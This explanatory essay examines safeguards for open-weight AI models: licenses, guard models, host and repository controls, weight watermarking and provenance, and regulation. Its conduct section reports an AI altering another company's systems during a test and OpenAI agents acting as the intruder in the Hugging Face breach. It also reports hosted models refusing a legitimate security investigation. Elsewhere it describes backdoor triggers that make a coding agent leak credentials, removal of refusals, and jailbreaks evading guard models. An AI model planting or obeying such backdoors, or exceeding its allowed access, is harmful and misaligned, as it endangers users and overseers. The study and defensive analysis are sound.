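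Kimi K3 shows how much influence a license can have over hosts. Webster and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call the license's $20 million threshold "comically low" and argue that nearly every cloud company that resells models will have to sign an agreement with Moonshot. Few people own hardware that can run the model, so most will use it through Moonshot or a host that has signed, according to a New York Times report summarized in Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*. Huxiu reports that Moonshot has discussed revenue shares of up to 30% with companies including Microsoft and DigitalOcean.

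Each such agreement gives the developer a named partner that keeps logs and can ban users. A developer could make safeguards a condition of signing, such as requiring the host to run a guard model. The published accounts of Moonshot's agreements mention payment but not safety. TMTPost's *免费的代价* likewise describes Chinese developers' licenses as becoming a way to charge money.

This influence is also limited. SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025 and would fall below every threshold in the comparison. Small hosts are also the least likely to employ people who investigate misuse. A safety condition would therefore need to cover hosts of every size, unlike a condition designed to collect revenue. It would have little effect on models that run on a laptop, since their users need no host.

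### The cost to honest users

Use restrictions conflict with the established meaning of open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, requires a license to allow use in every field, and it declared in 2023 that Llama 2's license did not qualify. The dispute is partly about marketing, because "open source" attracts developers and Meta had used the term. But the rule also has a practical purpose. A programmer can combine 50 components without a lawyer if none of them restricts what the finished product is used for. If ten of them forbid different purposes, the programmer has to check the product, and everything its customers might do with it, against all ten licenses.

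License restrictions mostly burden people who mean no harm. Someone who plans a fraud already risks prison, so a possible breach-of-contract claim adds almost no deterrence. A clinic that wants to test whether a model can help read scans may drop the idea when it finds a ban on interpreting medical results. Henderson and Lemley consider such blanket bans arguably harmful in themselves, and they warn that broad terms discourage good-faith research into models' flaws. They also doubt that developers would use their powers well, since a company has a stronger commercial reason to sue a competitor than to sue someone who harasses strangers.

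They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are illegal, since a statute binds people who never accepted a license, and public prosecutors can enforce it. They also advise developers to rely more on technical measures, though this is hard to do when anyone can remove a model's refusals for a few dollars. The First Amendment prevents American lawmakers from banning much hate speech and disinformation, but a private license could forbid both if courts enforced it. Supporters of licenses see this as a way to cover harms that the law can't address. Critics object that it could let a handful of companies restrict lawful speech by people who use their models.

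## Who can apply safeguards after the weights are out?

Companies that run a published model for other people can still filter requests, keep records and ban users, and sites that distribute models can take down altered copies. Each controls only its own machines or pages, and none can stop someone who already has the files and the hardware to run them. Their influence is therefore greatest over the largest models, which few people can run at home.

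### Guard models

A company can download a guard model and run it alongside an open-weight model. Most of these guard models are small language models fine-tuned to judge whether a prompt or an answer is allowed. Meta trained the first Llama Guard in 2023 on about 14,000 examples. Alibaba used 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard in 2025, according to a comparison in *TRACE* (2026). IBM publishes a similar family of guard models called Granite Guardian.

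Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard check for fixed kinds of harm, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard judges text by rules that the operator writes and explains its decisions. Custom rules suit a hospital, which needs to allow questions about overdoses that a school might block. But the operator has to write good rules, because *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a rival guard, tested the model and found that it comes with no default policy.

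Independent testing suggests that guard models can be much less accurate on new prompts than on public ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models, not including gpt-oss-safeguard, on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate, judging 85.3% of the prompts correctly. It judged 91% of the 1,300 prompts from public collections correctly, but only 33.8% of the 145 new ones. Young suspects that the guard models had seen many of the public prompts in training.

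The new set was also harder. The public set included several hundred ordinary conversations, which are easy to approve, while 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, and many of those were disguised as business or research requests. So some of the drop would probably have occurred even if Qwen3Guard had never seen the public prompts. A five-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian lost only 6.5 points between the two sets.

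The three versions of Llama Guard in the test approved 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. The low catch rate may be partly due to a difference in what counts as harmful. Most of the harmful prompts were known jailbreaks, and a guard that looks for dangerous subjects might pass a jailbreak that doesn't mention one.

Guard models also raise false alarms. *Exstill* (2026), whose researchers built a competing guard, reports a test on 72,229 items in six languages. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of harmless content, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. However, Llama Guard 4 was much worse than the others at detecting harm.

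Such rates are a serious problem when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 10 of a company's 10,000 daily requests are harmful, and that its guard catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. The share of alarms that are correct is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 9{,}990} = \frac{9}{1{,}008} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The company would block 999 harmless requests to stop nine harmful ones. Real traffic is probably easier to judge than test prompts, so the false alarm rate should be lower. A company can also do what Anthropic does and send flagged requests to a larger classifier instead of blocking them outright.

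Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards around a model become "effectively meaningless" once its weights are open. That is true for someone who controls the machine, because they can leave the guard model off. But if a bank runs a guard model, the claim is too strong for the bank's customers, who can't switch it off, just as they couldn't switch off Anthropic's.

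### What a business has to supply itself

A business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers takes on work that the provider of a closed model would do. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced joint guidance on this work, which Microsoft and Nvidia published in October 2026. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories, from cybersecurity to bias, and 30 narrower types.

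The guidance advises a business to find out where a file came from before testing how it behaves, according to Help Net Security. If the publisher signed the file, the business can confirm that nobody has changed it since. Without a signature, the business should record the file's integrity as an unresolved risk.

Behavioral tests can't replace this check, because someone may have trained the model to misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to come across it. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid such a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and one rented processor. When the altered model worked as a coding agent and saw the trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

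A model file can also be dangerous before the model produces any text. Developers have often distributed models in the Pickle format, which can run hidden code when someone opens the file. Researchers at F5 Labs warn that the hosting site's scans don't guarantee that a file is safe.

Once a model is in use, Microsoft and Nvidia recommend filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who can use it and how often, and keeping human oversight. A business can update these controls quickly when a new threat appears, whereas new weights may take much longer to arrive. The business should also watch for newly reported vulnerabilities and for changes in the repository the model came from. A closed provider would do much of this for all its customers, but a business running published weights has to do it itself, and a small one may have nobody to do it.

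Some shared tools may reduce the work of applying safeguards. On December 1, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, which combines common definitions of risk with tests and further training to correct the weaknesses the tests find, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. The company Artificial Analysis uses the same definitions in a public safety ranking of open and closed models, which tests legitimate requests as well as harmful ones so that a model can't do well by refusing everything. Nvidia and Microsoft profit when businesses adopt open models, so their tools are likely to serve customers who worry about risk better than they serve critics who would rather not see a model released.

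### Companies that host models

An inference provider sees every prompt, so it could run most of a closed developer's safeguards if it chose to.

Some large hosts check models before offering them. Microsoft tested DeepSeek R1 for harmful behavior and reviewed its security before adding it to the Azure AI Foundry hosting service, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. Microsoft also scans prominent models for malicious code and signs of tampering, but warns that no scan can find everything. It leaves customers to decide which developers they trust. Nvidia signs the models in its hosting software so that customers can detect changes.

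These checks protect customers from a bad model, but hosts have less reason to pay for measures that protect other people from customers who misuse it, such as identity checks, usage records and staff to investigate them. A strict host may lose business to a more permissive one that serves the same weights. When Agarwal audited Kimi K3, for example, a second host offered the model without the filter that Moonshot ran on its own service.

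A host can offer many of the usual controls and still restrain its customers very little. Abliteration.ai's site, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, for example, advertises written policies, audits and separate keys for each project. A company can use these to supervise its own staff, but because the customer sets the policy, they do little to stop a customer who intends harm.

How much careful hosting helps therefore depends on who is looking for a model. If nine of ten hosts refuse a request, a determined person can still use the tenth. Someone acting on impulse may give up after the first refusal, and anyone who keeps trying leaves a record with each host that keeps one. Hosts could make better use of those records by warning one another about banned customers, but this would raise the same privacy problems as monitoring at a single company.

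### Sites that distribute models

A repository such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page or restrict who may download it, but it cannot see what people do with a copy afterwards.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Stokel-Walker describes applying Hugging Face's content policy to uncensored models as an emerging challenge.

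A rule against models made for harm is hard to apply because a model's purpose isn't always clear. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, suggests that repositories limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, according to WXXI News. The purpose is plain when a model is advertised for cyberattacks, but an abliterated model with no description could equally be for a criminal, a security tester or someone tired of mistaken refusals. Deleting every model with a tag like "abliterated" would affect all three, and uploaders would soon stop using the tags.

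Whether a model's refusals have been removed is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is. For example, a ban on altered copies of GLM-5.3 would leave up the original, which helps with hacking just as readily. A repository would have to test models to judge them by what they can do. Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to find and remove models that break their policies, and they call for infrastructure that can evaluate thousands of models.

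Takedowns can still make altered models harder to find, especially for people who wouldn't know where else to look, but Lin and colleagues found that other platforms carry many of the same models. Weidmann, whose program automates abliteration, is working to keep it available in case repositories begin removing such models.

Hugging Face's policy may change under a new owner. Nvidia has agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, but Infosecurity Magazine still described the purchase as expected in early December. Nvidia would then own the main distribution site for open models. It would have the money to pay for better moderation, but because it sells the processors that run these models, it would also have a commercial reason to keep the site as open as possible.

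### Tracing a copy

A repository or developer that wants to act against a model first has to identify it. People rename, alter and re-upload model files, and the label may be missing or false.

A signature identifies an exact copy of the weights file. The publisher runs the file through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches after fine-tuning, quantization or merging. Users can therefore detect tampering, but they can't use the signature to trace an altered copy back to its source. Someone who publishes a compressed version has to sign it again, and users then have to trust that person.

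A watermark is a hidden mark that is meant to survive changes. Some watermarks shift which words a model chooses, so that a detector can later recognize its text. If the software that picks the words adds the watermark, a user can turn the watermark off. Developers can train the watermark into the weights instead, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such watermarks can become undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (deleting some of the weights).

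Other watermarks are in the weights themselves. In a simplified version, the developer picks a secret pattern $k$ of +1s and −1s, one for each of $n$ weights, and adds a tiny nudge $\varepsilon k_i$ to each weight $\theta_i$. Given a suspect copy with weights $\tilde\theta_i$, the developer computes

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i(\tilde\theta_i - \theta_i).$$

Changes unrelated to the pattern mostly cancel out, so $s$ is close to $\varepsilon$ if the mark is there. Suppose the nudge is 0.001 and four-bit rounding adds errors of about 0.03 per weight, 30 times the size of the nudge. Averaged over a million weights, those errors shrink to about $0.03/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.00003$, so the mark is still easy to detect. Averaging the model with an unmarked one would halve the mark, but it would still be detectable.

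Existing methods of hiding a pattern in a model's weights have withstood considerable efforts to remove the pattern, but they remain vulnerable to combinations of changes and to distillation, which trains a new model on the old one's answers. The new model has its own weights, so it doesn't inherit the pattern.

A developer can sometimes trace a model without having marked it. Models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned copy's weights usually stay close to the original's. Statistical tests can therefore detect whether two models have a common origin, and researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone.

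| Tool | What it can show | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The file is exactly what the publisher released | Any change to the file |
| Text watermark added by the software | The text came from a marked service | Switching it off |
| Text watermark trained into the weights | The text came from a marked model | Sometimes fine-tuning, quantization, merging or pruning |
| Pattern in the weights | The file derives from a marked model | Distillation, or several kinds of change combined |
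| Parentage test | Two models share an origin | Merging and distillation, for most current methods |

Comparing two models takes little computing, but Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing the lineage of every model on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, while people may upload thousands of new models a day. Most methods also assume that a model has one parent, so they can't handle merges or measure how much each parent contributed. Any method will sometimes be wrong, so a repository that uses one to decide what to delete could remove people's work by mistake.

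A more ambitious idea is proof of training, in which a developer uses cryptography to show that it trained a model in a certain way, for example without a particular set of documents. This would let outsiders check a claim about data filtering without seeing the data. Producing the proof currently takes far too much computation for models trained on trillions of tokens.

Developers have shown little public interest in these tools. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tracing for safety purposes in the reports they read for ten popular families of language models and several image and video generators commonly used to make deepfakes.

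### How far hardware keeps people within reach

The larger a model is, the more of its users need one of these companies. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop can now remove a model's safeguards (WXXI News). That is true for small models. A $400 laptop with eight gigabytes of free memory can hold about 14 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has 200 times as many.

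Even after quantization, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Someone willing to wait could instead keep the weights on a disk and read them as needed. At seven gigabytes per second, reading all of them for every token would take 200 seconds, so an answer of 500 tokens would take more than a day. Many of the largest models use only a small share of their weights for each token. If that share were 2%, the same answer would take about 33 minutes. That is too slow for an agent that has to work through hundreds of steps, but fast enough for someone with a single dangerous question.

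Most people who want to run the largest open-weight models at full speed have to use someone else's hardware. An inference provider can see their prompts. A cloud company that rents out whole processors usually can't, but it bills its customers and could check who they are. Governments and well-funded criminal groups can buy the hardware and avoid both. For everyone else, a few dozen hosts and cloud companies can make the largest models meaningfully harder to misuse, provided that most of those companies try.

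This advantage probably won't last long. Epoch AI estimates that small models catch up with the best systems within a year, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was already about two months behind when its weights came out. If the pattern still holds, a model of similar ability could run on a home computer within about ten months of that release, and its users wouldn't need a host or a cloud company.

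## Should capable models be published without durable safeguards?

Few people in this debate object to publishing models that can do little harm. They disagree about the most capable models, because once the weights are published, anyone can remove the refusals and nobody can recall the model. Whether to publish probably depends on the type of danger. Programmers can often fix a software flaw soon after someone finds it, so wide access to a model that finds flaws also helps defenders, but nobody can protect a population from a new virus that quickly.

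### The case for publishing

In July 2026 the US government was considering action against Chinese open-weight models after Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24, technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to ban open weights. Nvidia's copy lists 25 signatories. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). CBS News later counted more than 70 companies, and Microsoft's copy had over 270 signatories by August 3.

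The signatories argue that startups, hospitals and universities can build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task. They add that competition between developers, and between the companies that host their models, pushes prices down, and that customers can keep their data on their own machines and don't depend on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think closed models are also dangerous, because they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and because a few providers become single points of failure for everyone.

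*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examined similar claims and found support for most of them, with limits. Training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, which few university groups could pay, and Meta gave the models away. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later on the same weights, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. But some research also needs the training data. Open weights also do little to reduce concentration in the market for AI processors, and Nvidia, which leads that market, was among the first to sign the letter.

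The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best concrete example of a defender who needed open weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company wanted AI agents to analyze the log and reconstruct what the intruder had done, which required submitting real attack commands and exploit code. The safeguards on hosted models blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, never left the company's systems.

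A closed provider could fix the refusals by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. The defender would still have to send its credentials to another company and get approved before the emergency. Based on the episode, Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own infrastructure, but adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

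The intruder was a group of OpenAI's own agents, running on closed models. The programmer who writes as antirez says the first serious AI accident is also likely to happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff test a new model or misjudge its power. He believes AI may soon be very dangerous, but ranks open weights as the mildest of the risks. His argument is about accidents, though, and the case for restraint is based mainly on deliberate misuse.

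Safeguards outside the model can also limit misuse. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points to social media platforms that moderate content, security companies that fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers that control fertilizer and synthetic biology materials. These protections work no matter which model an attacker uses, and they are the only ones that still apply to models already in circulation.

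### The case for holding back

The main argument for restraint is that a developer can't correct a mistake. As an illustration, suppose that a model brings benefits worth 10 units a year for five years, and that there is a 4% chance that it also enables harm worth 200 units a year. The expected value of publishing it is

$$10 \times 5 - 0.04 \times 200 \times 5 = 10,$$

so publication looks worthwhile. If the developer instead served the model through an API and withdrew it after one month of harm, the expected harm would fall from 40 units to less than one. Serving the model would then be the better choice even if it brought only a quarter of the benefits. A release can therefore pass a cost-benefit test and still be the wrong decision. The advantage of waiting disappears if the developer would never notice the harm, or if a competitor publishes an equivalent model anyway.

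Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the letter in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and that danger is the same whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

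His second worry is misuse, where he thinks open weights may carry more risk than closed models. He disagrees with the letter that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that broad access could help attackers more, because a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defense would take years even in the best case.

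The letter's signatories argue mostly from cyberattacks and Amodei mostly from viruses, so they disagree less than they seem to. Defenders can use a model to find and repair the software flaws that attackers look for. That argument doesn't apply to biology, where knowing how a virus could become more dangerous doesn't protect anyone until a vaccine or treatment exists.

Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He mentions research on modular training that might make open weights safer, and thinks testing should show whether such methods work. He does not specify in his post what test result should stop a release. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on open competitors, although the tests he proposes would apply to its models too. Many of the letter's signatories profit from open weights because they sell processors,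 host open models or build products on them.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further. In *AI #179 Part 2*, he headed his discussion of the letter "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". The evidence on refusal training supports him, since no published method has kept refusals in place against a determined person with the weights. The best evidence against his view comes from data filtering, but researchers have tested its resistance to tampering only on models far smaller and weaker than the leading ones. Casper and colleagues are less certain. They consider it unclear how effective safeguards for open-weight models will eventually be and how much risk those models add to that of closed ones.

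### What does a release add?

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open weights by marginal risk, the difference a release makes to a particular danger. If a model only repeats what a search engine or an existing model already provides, its marginal risk is close to zero. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" that people should evaluate the risks of openness this way.

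The test has six steps, which Kapoor and colleagues worked through for two dangers.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Who would do what? | Hackers or states search programs for weaknesses | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| How large is the risk already? | Attackers have long had free search tools | People used photo editors and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
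| What defenses exist? | Defenders run the same tools first and pay for reports of flaws | Platforms can take down known images |
| What do open models add? | No known case of successful malicious use | Users can train a model on a specific person; many real cases |
| Can new defenses keep up? | Yes, AI also helps defenders find flaws | Hardly, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

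They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. The first assessment dates from February 2024 and needs to be redone, because GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on Firefox. The researchers treat writing malicious software as a separate danger that needs its own analysis.

When they applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the studies incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models made things worse, though this doesn't mean the studies were wrong. Some of the disagreement in this field came from people examining different steps. For example, one study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, while a critic points out that the same information is online.

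Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't settle whether to publish. It doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits of release, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

The result of a marginal risk assessment also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and reports that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they mean. With the second baseline, small increases in risk can accumulate unnoticed over a series of releases, as Wallace and colleagues warned when they tested gpt-oss. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this a "boiling frog" effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects particularly to comparing each open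 release with the previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope". Comparing an open model with a closed one is also a problem because the closed model's provider can later withdraw it, and the open model that seemed to add no risk would then be the only one left with the dangerous ability.

A developer can fairly reply that withholding one model does nothing about the others. For a company acting alone, it is reasonable to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk its model would add to what already exists. A government can set rules for every developer under its authority, so it should consider the total risk from all their models. Problems arise when the whole industry judges releases by marginal risk and nobody is responsible for the total.

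### Tiers, delays and schedules

Several proposals would let developers publish most models and restrict a few. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model's weights if the risk stays acceptable even after someone removes the model's refusals. A yellow model gets a staged or restricted release, and the developer suspends the release of a red one. The boundaries depend partly on society's defenses, such as whether companies that make DNA to order screen their orders. A model could therefore move from yellow to green without changing. But published weights reach every country at once, including those with the weakest checks.

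Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, suggest that for some powerful models, only approved researchers should be able to download the weights, much as medical databases give vetted scientists access to patients' records. The weakness of this plan is that a single leak makes the model public. If 1,000 approved users each had a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be

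$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Meta restricted its first Llama model to approved users in 2023, but copies soon circulated without permission. Özcan and colleagues also propose sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model on someone else's machines and never receive the weights. A sandbox reduces the risk of a leak but removes much of the independence that makes open weights attractive. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

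Developers can also delay publication while defenders prepare. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, giving security partners time to find and fix flaws before it published the weights. A delay works best when defenders know what to repair and can do so quickly. A few months would achieve much less against a new virus, unless governments used the time for a specific measure, such as requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders.

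Leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it in return for the laboratories publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. These companies now keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear that competitors will copy them.

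The proposal assumes that people will use open models no matter who makes them. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. In a 2025 government test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, while American reference models complied with 8%. A business that switched to an American model might therefore get one that is harder for its customers to misuse, but the switch would not hinder someone who alters the weights.

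A delay alone wouldn't make the scheduled models safe either. If a laboratory published every model a year late, a dangerous ability would become public a year after it first appeared. Protection would have to come from the evaluation and from the evaluator's power to stop a release. The institute admits that there may be only a narrow range of models that are strong enough to beat Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish.

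### Rules for a model nobody can recall

Without common rules, one company's caution has little effect on the others. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which warned in 2025 that its closed Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons. Shortly afterwards, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 with few constraints, even though it scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no rule required DeepSeek to check before publishing it.

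The European Union's AI Act has the most developed rules. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with a partial exemption for models released under a free and open-source license. Developers of these models do not have to prepare the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A license that requires large hosts to pay, like Kimi K3's, may not qualify for the exemption.

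The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.7 \times 10^{13} \approx 10^{25}.$$

Above that line, an open-weight developer has the same duties as a closed one. It must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Once the weights are published, such an order could stop the developer from distributing more copies but could not retrieve the existing ones.

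The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, was finalized in July 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open weights after release. It therefore concentrates on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that will use the model.

In the United States, the voluntary review under the order of June 2, 2026, apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this to an industry campaign that he thinks was right to oppose a ban but went too far in winning an exemption from review. He points to Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same testing. An unmodified model can cause such accidents, so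 the test is worth running even though criminals can strip a model's refusals.

Two bills introduced in Congress in late July 2026 show how hard it is to write one rule for both API-only models and models with published weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis, with fines of around $20 million a day. Nobody can do this once a model's weights are published, so the bill as introduced exempts open-weight models. Removing the exemption would in effect ban large open-weight releases, but if it stays, the bill's requirements would apply only to companies that can already shut down their models.

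According to a preliminary account by Mowshowitz, who had not yet studied the full text, the FRONTIER Act would turn much of the existing state legislation into federal law and permanently prevent states from enforcing their own versions. It would also create an emergency power to shut models down and a licensing system for companies with very high revenue and AI spending. Some supporters of open weights fear that a regulator could later lower the revenue and spending thresholds. Mowshowitz replies that no law can both prevent catastrophes and guarantee everyone the right to publish any model, whatever the government learns about it.

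The bill builds on California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both state laws require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. An open-weight developer can comply, but it can report only the incidents it hears about.

MacCarthy would go further and ban any model, open or closed, that fails a mandatory safety review. Critics usually object that weights spread around the world within minutes, so only law-abiding companies would obey. He answers that most people get models from a site like Hugging Face or run them through a large cloud company, and American law can reach both. Meta's failure to remove copies of its first Llama model suggests that small models would still circulate widely despite a ban. A ban would work better for the largest models, which few people can run without a host.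 American law would still not reach hosts and users abroad, so MacCarthy wants an agreement with China on models that fail the review.
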